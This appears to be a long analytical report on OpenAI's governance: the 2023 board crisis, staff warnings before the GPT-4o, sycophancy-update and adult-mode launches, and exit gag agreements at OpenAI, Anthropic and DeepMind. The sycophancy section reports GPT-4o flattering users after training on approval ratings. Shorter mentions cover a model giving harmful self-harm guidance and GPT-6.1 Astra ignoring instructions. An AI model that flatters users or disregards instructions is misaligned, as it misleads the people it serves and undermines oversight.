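Toner gave the clearest testimony on why the board gave way. She said Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats that they would leave en masse" and "changed the calculus" for the directors when they considered how best to serve the non-profit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

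The two effects of Microsoft's offer correspond to p and L in the condition for a successful threat, p × L > C. The offer raised p, the directors' estimate of the chance of a mass departure, because staff now had somewhere to go together. It also raised L, the loss if they left, which for the outside directors was mostly damage to the mission because they held no shares. Departing researchers might otherwise have scattered among several companies, whereas at Microsoft most of the team would continue the same work under Altman, answerable to Microsoft's shareholders and outside the non-profit's control. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it.

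Suppose the directors had put the cost of taking Altman back at 40 points on some scale of harm to the mission.

| | p | L | p × L | The board's best choice if C = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Microsoft's offer | 30% | 50 | 15 | Hold firm |
| If the offer had raised only p | 70% | 50 | 35 | Hold firm |
| If the offer had raised only L | 30% | 80 | 24 | Hold firm |
| After the offer raised both | 70% | 80 | 56 | Give way |

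The numbers are invented, but they show how directors who could contemplate OpenAI's destruction on Saturday might reasonably surrender on Tuesday.

Employees and investors could have lost an enormous amount of money. OpenAI had arranged a tender offer in which the investment firm Thrive Capital, and possibly others, would buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and nobody had yet wired the money. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged the sale "as good as dead" without Altman and thought the venture capital firms' investments could fall to zero. Customers were already approaching Anthropic and another rival, Cohere.

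Unvested stock normally discourages resignations, but the dismissal had weakened that effect. An engineer with $1 million of unvested stock gives up very little by leaving a company that 700 colleagues are about to abandon, because the stock would lose most of its value. Each signature therefore reduced what other employees stood to lose by resigning.

Microsoft was also prepared to replace some of the lost wealth. By Saturday it had the paperwork for a new company that could take in OpenAI's staff, and it planned to buy out their equity for roughly $25 billion. The American Bazaar attributes that estimate to Microsoft, while Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* attributes it to one of OpenAI's co-founders. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, although founders and early employees held far more than recent recruits.

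Current and former staff later told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft had largely been a bluff, according to Wccftech. Many employees did not want to work there, and some doubted that Microsoft would honour its verbal promise to match their pay, according to Best of AI's summary of the same article. This did not weaken the threat at the time, because its force depended on how likely the directors thought staff were to leave. But the staff were lucky that the board did not wait a few more days to see who actually resigned.

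### Why staff signed

Fewer employees were loyal to Altman than the number of signatures suggests. Sutskever had written the case for dismissing him but signed because, as CTech quoted him, "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed". Murati signed despite her complaints. According to a trial report on Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to safety. Witnesses in a lawsuit about Altman's conduct are not a random sample of the signatories, and the messages of support on Saturday suggest that many others did want Altman himself back. Still, the three cases show that some people signed despite serious doubts about him.

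Almost all employees had a financial reason to sign, whatever they thought of Altman. Equity packages were typically worth about $2 million over four years, and the tender offer would have let employees sell some of that equity within weeks. Sutskever said under oath that he had not been worried about his own equity. Few employees have testified about theirs, so it is impossible to say how many would have signed if their shares had been safe whether or not they did.

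Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. By Monday night only 23 of the 770 employees had not signed, so a missing name was conspicuous. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". As in Granovetter's threshold model, though, peer pressure explains the last signatures much better than the first few hundred. There is also some doubt about who organised the letter. Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft it, which could be consistent with Murati's testimony that staff had organised it and Microsoft had not.

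The board's silence was probably the main reason these people united. Their first complaint was about "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman", and the board had given employees who disliked Altman no evidence to weigh against the obvious damage. A detailed, well-supported explanation on Friday would not have saved the tender offer, but it might have split the staff. Even 200 people willing to stay would have left Shear with some staff to run the company.

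According to Sherwood News, 41 of the 702 signers on the leaked list, about 6 percent, had left OpenAI by September 2024. Loyalty and financial interest could explain this low figure equally well. Altman's return had removed the signers' stated reason for leaving, so the figure does not show how many would have resigned if he had not returned.

### Microsoft's part in the outcome

Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, called Microsoft "clearly the power player", and Toner's testimony partly supports that view. But Microsoft and other investors had begun applying pressure over the weekend, and the board still chose Shear on Sunday night. Between then and Tuesday, Microsoft offered the staff jobs and the staff threatened to take them. Nadella testified that he made the offer because many employees were already planning to quit and he did not want recruiters to pick them off.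 The staff's anger therefore helped to produce the offer that made their threat believable, and probably neither the anger nor the offer alone would have been enough to reverse the board's decision.

Microsoft had more say than the staff in choosing OpenAI's new directors. WIRED reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two, although Nadella described their input as suggestions. Bret Taylor, who became the new board's chair, pointed out that the outgoing board formally made the appointments.

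### If the chief executive had been the opponent

Staff who want to stop a release would have few of these advantages. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff were defending the chief executive, who normally controls their pay and promotion, so he had good reason to protect them. If staff oppose a launch he wants, he can remove them from the project or dismiss the organisers. Microsoft, which had put billions into OpenAI, was willing to spend billions more to keep the team together under a leader it trusted. Such an investor seems unlikely to pay for a walkout intended to delay a profitable product.

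Staff who asked for a release to be postponed would also be acting against their own financial interests. For an engineer with $2 million in OpenAI stock, getting Altman back protected all of it. If postponing a release lowered the share price by 10 percent, the same engineer would lose $200,000. Some people would accept that loss, but 97 percent of a company is unlikely to sign a letter asking for the delay.

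The directors were also unusually easy to defeat because they had legal control but no shares, no support from investors and, by Monday, almost no employees willing to work under them. A founder with most of the votes could refuse to leave even after losing as many staff.

The outcome may have made it harder to object to releases later. Toner and McCauley had pressed Altman over safety reviews and what he told the board. Nadella testified that he proposed "mostly general business leaders" to replace the old board because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Campbell, who had signed the letter to keep OpenAI from falling apart, worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, and she left.

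## Staff warnings before product releases at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave together in November 2023 because nearly all of them wanted the same outcome. Objections to a product release, by contrast, usually come from a few people, who report a problem to their managers and carry on working. Staff raised concerns this way about the GPT-4o model in May 2024, an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and an "adult mode" that would have let ChatGPT write erotica. OpenAI released the model and the update but shelved adult mode.

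### One week to test GPT-4o

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. That autumn it announced a preparedness team to study catastrophic risks, and GPT-4o was the first big model to undergo the team's new tests. OpenAI's leaders had set a May 2024 launch date. According to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal, the company invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

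The people who complained had evidence about the testing process but none that the model was dangerous, and they expected the model to pass. Their position was weak because, if they said a short test might miss something, executives could reply that the test had found nothing alarming.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The company had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A member of the preparedness team, who spoke anonymously, thought one week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time with the results.

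In April the same team member had agreed on a fallback plan with Mira Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This plan is the best evidence of staff influence on the launch, because it made acting on a bad result much cheaper. Suppose a month's delay would cost $30 million and launching the older version would cost $5 million. A test result that implied $10 million of expected harm would justify the switch but not the delay. But the plan also protected the launch date, and it was useful only if one week was long enough to find a problem.

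The Post's sources blamed the release date that OpenAI's leaders had set and did not mention a competitor. But OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, so the leaders may well have had Google in mind when they chose the date. The complaints did not change the release. Held said that OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future.

Jan Leike resigned a few days after the launch. He had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for experiments. OpenAI founded the team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power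 the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Leike's resignation is weak evidence about whether GPT-4o was safe, because the preparedness team was responsible for testing it. It is better evidence about how OpenAI divided its resources. A research team that competes with products for the same chips can gradually lose computing power without executives announcing a decision that staff could protest. Leike's departure did not win the team more computing power, since OpenAI moved its members to other parts of the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe later lawsuits by eight state attorneys general that cite the unfulfilled pledge of computing power as part of a "façade of safety".

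### The update that flattered users

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by May 2025. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's responses using several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the responses that score well. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that a new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Such a shift can change which response scores higher. Suppose an honest response to a bad business idea scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If accuracy counts for 80 percent of the total, the honest response scores higher,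 by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two count equally, the flattering response scores higher, by 7 to 6.

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the launch, and it later changed how it would use each of them.

| Evidence | What it showed | How OpenAI used it in April | What OpenAI promised in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results, but no launch test measured sycophancy | As a reason to launch | Add tests for sycophancy |
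| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether malicious users could cause direct harm | As a bar that the model had to clear | Let faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch too |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users liked the new version | As the main reason to launch | Block a launch despite a good trial if other evidence is bad enough |
| Hands-on sessions by expert testers | Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off | As a subjective warning, which it overruled | Give these sessions more weight in the final decision |

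OpenAI wrote that it had considered withholding the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that launching it had been "the wrong call". The review does not name who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

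The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers had described the problem. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. The difference matters because managers can easily dismiss a feeling that something is slightly off, whereas a complaint that the model praises users in over-the-top language is specific enough to check.

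The pressure came more from usage figures than from a fixed deadline or a particular rival product, which neither account mentions. In 2023 Turley's team began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among researchers who cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Four employees said people in the trial were more likely to return each day to the new version.

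OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The March version that OpenAI had just restored was also too flattering. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and the March update was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a milder form of the fault still reached many of them.

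The testers' warnings did not affect the release, but they helped to change the launch rules after users complained. The pressure that the rules were meant to withstand continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

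### Adult mode

OpenAI staff argued about chatbots and intimacy before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its customers had fallen in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some staff thought it was too risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

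In October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced a council of outside advisers on well-being, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that Altman did not tell employees beforehand. He defended the plan by saying that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world", and suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. Because he made the promise publicly before most staff could comment, anyone who objected was asking him to break it.

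#### Who objected

OpenAI had set up a council that included psychologists and a physician to advise the company, which kept the final decision. When OpenAI briefed the council on ChatGPT's adult mode in January 2026, its members unanimously opposed it. They argued that people could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the protections. One member, pointing to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

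Employees raised similar concerns. They thought some people would use the feature compulsively, ask for increasingly extreme material or neglect their real relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, also opposed the plan. OpenAI fired her in January, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. TechSpot reported that the dismissal was not due to any issues she might have raised. Beiermeister told the Wall Street Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false", according to The American Bazaar. The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI fired her. However, colleagues saw a senior opponent of the plan lose her job while work on it continued, which may have discouraged some of them from objecting.

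Another senior employee reportedly resigned over adult mode. "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family," he told the Financial Times, as quoted in Tech Edition's *OpenAI abandons plans for adult chatbot amid internal and investor concerns*.

Errors in OpenAI's age checks also supported the objectors' case. The company planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour, but at times the system had mistaken about 12 percent of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate would have let as many as 12 million of them into erotic chats. A stricter system would have shut out more adults by mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers had a separate problem, because models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

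#### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature without a new date but said it was still coming. The company said it wanted to concentrate on other products, and that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the decision. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely, telling the Financial Times that it first wanted long-term research into the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). People at OpenAI had also discussed scrapping the project (The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*). The feature still had no launch date in early September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para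 adultos* (2026) appeared.

Staff objections were probably one cause of the reversal, since OpenAI itself mentioned internal concerns. They were not enough by themselves, because the company had heard the ethical case by January and kept working on the feature. By late March, some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web thought their objection may have been decisive. OpenAI was also dropping side projects, and closed its Sora video app the same week. It faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths. Another warning came from its competitor xAI, which had drawn worldwide condemnation after people used its Grok chatbot to make fake sexual images of real people, including children.

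The engineers' test results may have had more influence than the ethical arguments. An investor with no view on whether people should fall in love with chatbots can still see the danger in a system that lets one in eight minors through. The staff who measured that error gave investors a reason to object, whether or not the staff themselves wanted to stop the launch.

### Why a favourable score outweighs a tester's doubts

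In April 2025 the product team could measure daily use, which it wanted to increase, but the testers had no way to measure what they feared. Managers also notice the drawbacks of a delay immediately, but may never hear from people harmed by a flattering chatbot.

A trial can be precise and still mislead. People enjoy flattery, so a flattering model should do well in a trial that measures what they like. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault of this pleasant kind, that releasing a faulty update costs the company 10 units and that a delay costs 2. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 20 percent. Suppose also that trials go well for 90 percent of faulty updates and 60 percent of sound ones, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of faulty updates and 15 percent of sound ones. If the two kinds of evidence are otherwise independent, the odds of a fault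 after a good trial and a warning from testers are

(1/9) × (0.9/0.6) × (0.6/0.15) = 2/3

This is a probability of 40 percent, so the company should wait. But managers may assume that a good trial is reassuring, and that faulty updates do well only half as often as sound ones. Their calculation is

(1/9) × (1/2) × (0.6/0.15) = 2/9

or about 18 percent, and they launch. These managers have given the testers' warning its full weight. They have misunderstood what the trial can tell them.

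Testers can also be wrong. In the first calculation, if they feel uneasy about half of all faultless updates, their warning raises the chance of a fault to only about 17 percent, and launching is the better choice. They are also a small group with particular tastes. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. A company that ignored what its users liked would make different mistakes.

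Managers may also demand stronger evidence for a precaution than for a launch. OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea lapsed for months. The criticism was partly fair, because unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. But a reminder to take a break is a simple precaution, and it is strange to require stronger evidence for it than for changing the personality of a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

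### Giving testers' judgement more weight

If OpenAI kept a written log of every staff warning and what happened after each launch, it could find out how often its testers are right and estimate the rates that were invented for the calculation above. The log would also show whether anyone told managers about sycophancy in April 2025. Ignoring warnings would become legally riskier, since a plaintiff could use them to show that the company knew of a danger. The state attorneys general already argue that whistleblowers and other internal critics had given OpenAI reason to know about the dangers of its products. The same legal risk could lead executives to discourage staff from putting their worries in writing.

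A company could also require the decision-maker to answer each warning before the launch. Under such a rule, a manager in April 2025 might have had to explain which test would have detected the behaviour that bothered the testers. An honest answer would have revealed that no launch test measured sycophancy. The rule takes little effort and leaves the decision with the same person, but it would not stop an executive who understands the objection and disagrees with it. OpenAI, for example, still meant to proceed with adult mode after hearing its council's objections.

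OpenAI would have a stronger check if it named a person with the power to block a launch. In May 2025 it promised to block launches on qualitative evidence, but its review did not say who could do so. If the head of the product decides whether a warning is serious enough, the rule depends on the person with the most reason to launch. Someone outside the product team would judge more independently, though perhaps too cautiously, because they would be blamed for a bad launch and get little credit for a good one. The chief executive could keep the right to overrule a block if he gave written reasons.

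These measures would not have helped much in May 2024, when the testers complained that they had too little time to find problems to report. They needed a minimum testing period that OpenAI could not shorten to meet a launch date.

In September 2026, when staff at several companies were already arguing over unreleased models, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026)). The model often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker wants to be the app store for AI*. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's earlier promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. But ignored instructions are easy to count, so it is weak evidence that a tester's unease could now stop the release of a model with good scores.

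## Non-disparagement and confidentiality terms at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Employees who cannot change a decision from inside a company can leave and tell the public what worried them, but their contracts may limit what they can say. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's British staff discovered that some of their contracts also banned them from ever criticising the company.

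### What each kind of term forbids

A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement, is a promise not to reveal a company's private information. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even using public information. Some agreements also forbid people to mention that they have signed them.

Suppose an engineer finds that a new model gives usable instructions for making a poison in 3 of 20 test runs. The company launches the model anyway and the engineer resigns. The three terms would affect the engineer's conversations with a journalist in different ways:

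| What the engineer wants to say | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement clause | Ban on mentioning the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave usable instructions in 3 of 20 tests | Forbidden | Forbidden, because it reflects badly on the company | Allowed |
| Press reports show that the company launches models too hastily | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| I can't discuss the launch because I signed an agreement | Usually allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
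| I enjoyed working with the team | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

An engineer who has accepted all three terms can only praise the company or keep quiet. The ban on mentioning the agreement also makes the silence misleading, because a journalist who doesn't know that former staff have promised not to criticise their employer may conclude that they left happy.

Technology companies usually ask new employees to agree to confidentiality terms, which still apply after the employees leave. An engineer who refuses to sign anything when leaving is therefore free to criticise the company but still can't publish confidential test results.

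### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI's exit terms became public on 17 May 2024, the day Jan Leike explained why he had left the company. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that departing staff received an agreement forbidding them to criticise the company for life. Admitting that the agreement existed also breached it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

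Vox published many of the documents five days later. In the termination letter, OpenAI threatened to take back former employees' vested equity unless they signed a "release of claims" within 60 days. Such a release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past disputes, but OpenAI's came with the lifelong ban on criticism. People who signed received only the equity they already had. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take it back "egregious and unusual".

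In practice, people often had much less than 60 days. In two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for another two weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Most former employees signed under the pressure.

When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI made a different threat. It warned him in new papers that he would be unable to take part in future tender offers, the share sales it arranged for staff. He would still have owned his equity but might have had no way to sell it for years. OpenAI could have done this and still truthfully claimed that it had never taken anyone's vested equity. The founding documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who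 could join these sales. They also allowed it to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as generally capable as people. He told The New York Times that the equity he was risking was worth about $1.7 million, which he put at roughly 85 percent of his family's wealth. He expected to lose the equity but kept it because OpenAI withdrew its threat to take it away.

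#### What Altman knew

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May, a day after the first article. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that OpenAI had never taken any back. He also said he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

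The documents made Altman's account harder to believe. He had signed the holding company's founding papers on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page that Piper checked were his. Kwon had signed a termination letter that contained the threat, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Chief executives do sign long legal documents without reading them, so the signatures prove that Altman was responsible for the terms but not that he knew about them. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices.

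On 22 May, after the apology, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had signed, except where OpenAI had agreed not to criticise them in return, and promised to contact the people affected. Vox noted that OpenAI had still not committed to letting its critics sell their equity in tender offers. A month later CNBC reported that OpenAI would let current and former staff sell on the same terms.

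### How company stock raises the price of speaking

OpenAI never carried out its threat to cancel vested equity, but such a threat can keep people quiet even when the company is unlikely to act on it. The effect depends on how much of their wealth is in the company's stock.

Suppose three former employees each have $2 million in total, and each thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company will cancel their stock if they criticise it. Suppose also that losing a given percentage of their wealth feels equally bad to them however rich they are, so that falling from $2 million to $1 million hurts as much as falling from $1 million to $500,000. If s is the share of a person's wealth in company stock and p is the chance of losing it, the most that person would pay to be rid of the risk is

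$2 million × [1 − (1 − s)^p]

The results are as follows.

| Share of wealth in company stock | Left if the company cancels the stock | Average loss at a 10 percent risk | Most the person would pay to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $1.6 million | $40,000 | $44,000 |
| 50 percent | $1 million | $100,000 | $134,000 |
| 85 percent | $300,000 | $170,000 | $346,000 |

The third person has about four times as much stock at risk as the first, but the threat costs them almost eight times as much, because losing the stock would leave them with so little. Kokotajlo's figures put him in the bottom row. He also believed he was giving up the equity for certain, so in his view the price was far higher than $346,000.

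A former employee who loses money by speaking out gets almost none of the benefit, since a useful warning about a dangerous model mainly helps the public. Someone with a mild concern would have to be unusually public-spirited to risk a six-figure sum by voicing it, and the concerns that OpenAI's exit agreements suppressed were probably mostly mild.

Selling some stock each year and buying other investments makes staff less vulnerable to threats against their equity. But OpenAI decided when its staff could sell, so the company making the threat also controlled the main way to escape it.

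### Why OpenAI gave way within five days

Petitions with hundreds of names did not stop Google from signing its classified contract with the Pentagon, but OpenAI abandoned its exit terms five days after the first article. The main reason is that OpenAI had little to lose by conceding, so C was close to zero in the condition for a successful threat, p × L > C. OpenAI did not have to cancel a contract, delay a model or disappoint a customer. If it was telling the truth about never having taken back vested equity, it gave up only the silence of its former staff.

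The potential loss, L, was large because nearly every employee held the same kind of equity. Even employees who thought GPT-4o was safe and had never considered criticising the company could be angry that OpenAI could cancel equity they had already earned. Vox reported that the news caused "a firestorm" inside the company. Safety researchers usually have to persuade colleagues to care about a risk to strangers, but this risk was to their colleagues' own savings.

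The clause would also have hurt recruitment. A recruit offered $2 million in equity who sees a 5 percent chance of losing it will value the offer at no more than $1.9 million. To compensate, OpenAI would have to offer about $2.1 million. Across 500 recruits, that would cost about $53 million more, a large sum for a clause the company said it had never used.

Kwon said his team had already noticed the problem, so OpenAI might have changed the papers anyway. But a month had passed without an announcement. OpenAI soon responded to the first article with an apology and a promise to fix the papers, and it released former staff on the day of the second. The articles therefore almost certainly made the change faster and broader. They depended on former employees who leaked documents, and on Kokotajlo's willingness to confirm publicly what refusing to sign had cost him. In Hirschman's terms, leaving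 strengthened their voice, but they could use it only by risking the penalty they were complaining about.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes The New York Times' report that the group accused OpenAI of using "hardball tactics", including the exit agreements, to stop workers from voicing concerns.

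The signers argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments oversee them lightly. Confidentiality agreements prevented staff from taking concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not solve this, because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated.

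They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise these concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. To support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
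4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had largely met the first request two weeks before the letter appeared. It has partly met the second by publishing its policy on raising concerns, in October 2024, and by running an anonymous hotline. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Neither arrangement gives staff what the signers wanted most, an independent body of experts that can receive concerns directly from them. Google says its staff can use dedicated internal channels, which is also less than the letter asked for.

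The third request is harder to check because it concerns culture as well as rules. Many former staff and some current staff have criticised their companies since 2024, but it is hard to count those who wanted to and decided against it.

None of the three companies is known to have accepted the fourth request, which would let an employee publish secrets without penalty after deciding that the other channels had failed. An employee could be wrong about the danger, or could mistake a considered refusal for a failure to listen. The signers tried to limit this problem by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. This would give a company that wanted to keep its secrets a good reason to build one. But executives would still have to trust every employee's judgement about when the process had failed, which is probably why they have not agreed.

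### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements broke federal rules by discouraging staff from talking to regulators. According to the complaint, staff had to give up their right to SEC whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The non-disparagement terms made no exception for reporting securities violations.

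This argument was narrower than the open letter's, but in some ways more powerful. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The wording of an agreement can be enough to break the rule, so the complainants did not have to show that any model was dangerous or that OpenAI had silenced a particular person. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million to settle SEC charges over its agreements with staff.

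OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC does not normally confirm receiving complaints, so its silence does not show what it thought of this one. The rule is also limited in scope, protecting, for example, a report that OpenAI misled its investors about safety, but not a newspaper article about the same tests.

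### Anthropic's statement on its own agreements

Also in July 2024, users of the online forum LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had made people sign similar promises. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged there that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied the terms to vested equity, and had begun removing them in June after concluding that even this limited use conflicted with its mission.

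McCandlish told people who had signed that they were free to say so, and admitted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. That October it added a promise to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that no future non-disparagement clause would prevent staff from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed.

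These commitments cover safety, so their value depends on what counts as a safety concern. A former employee who says Anthropic tested a model too briefly is clearly raising one. It is less clear whether a complaint that the founders have too much control over the company would count, although their control could also affect whether it releases a dangerous model.

### DeepMind's lifelong clause

Google DeepMind kept its restrictions longer than OpenAI did. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, signed a confidentiality agreement in 2024 that, in his words, "forbids any criticism forever". The agreement had no exemption for disclosures that British law protects. He raised this with the company in a formal disclosure in September 2026, but nothing changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. He resigned in early October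 over Google's military work.

Sofia Liguori, who had also resigned over military contracts, left DeepMind on 20 October and published a resignation letter on her website, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). The next day she told the BBC that "in principle" she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Accounts differ slightly on who revealed the wording. IBTimes UK reports that Kirsch posted the clause on X that day, while Steinhorn credits Liguori with sharing the employment agreement.

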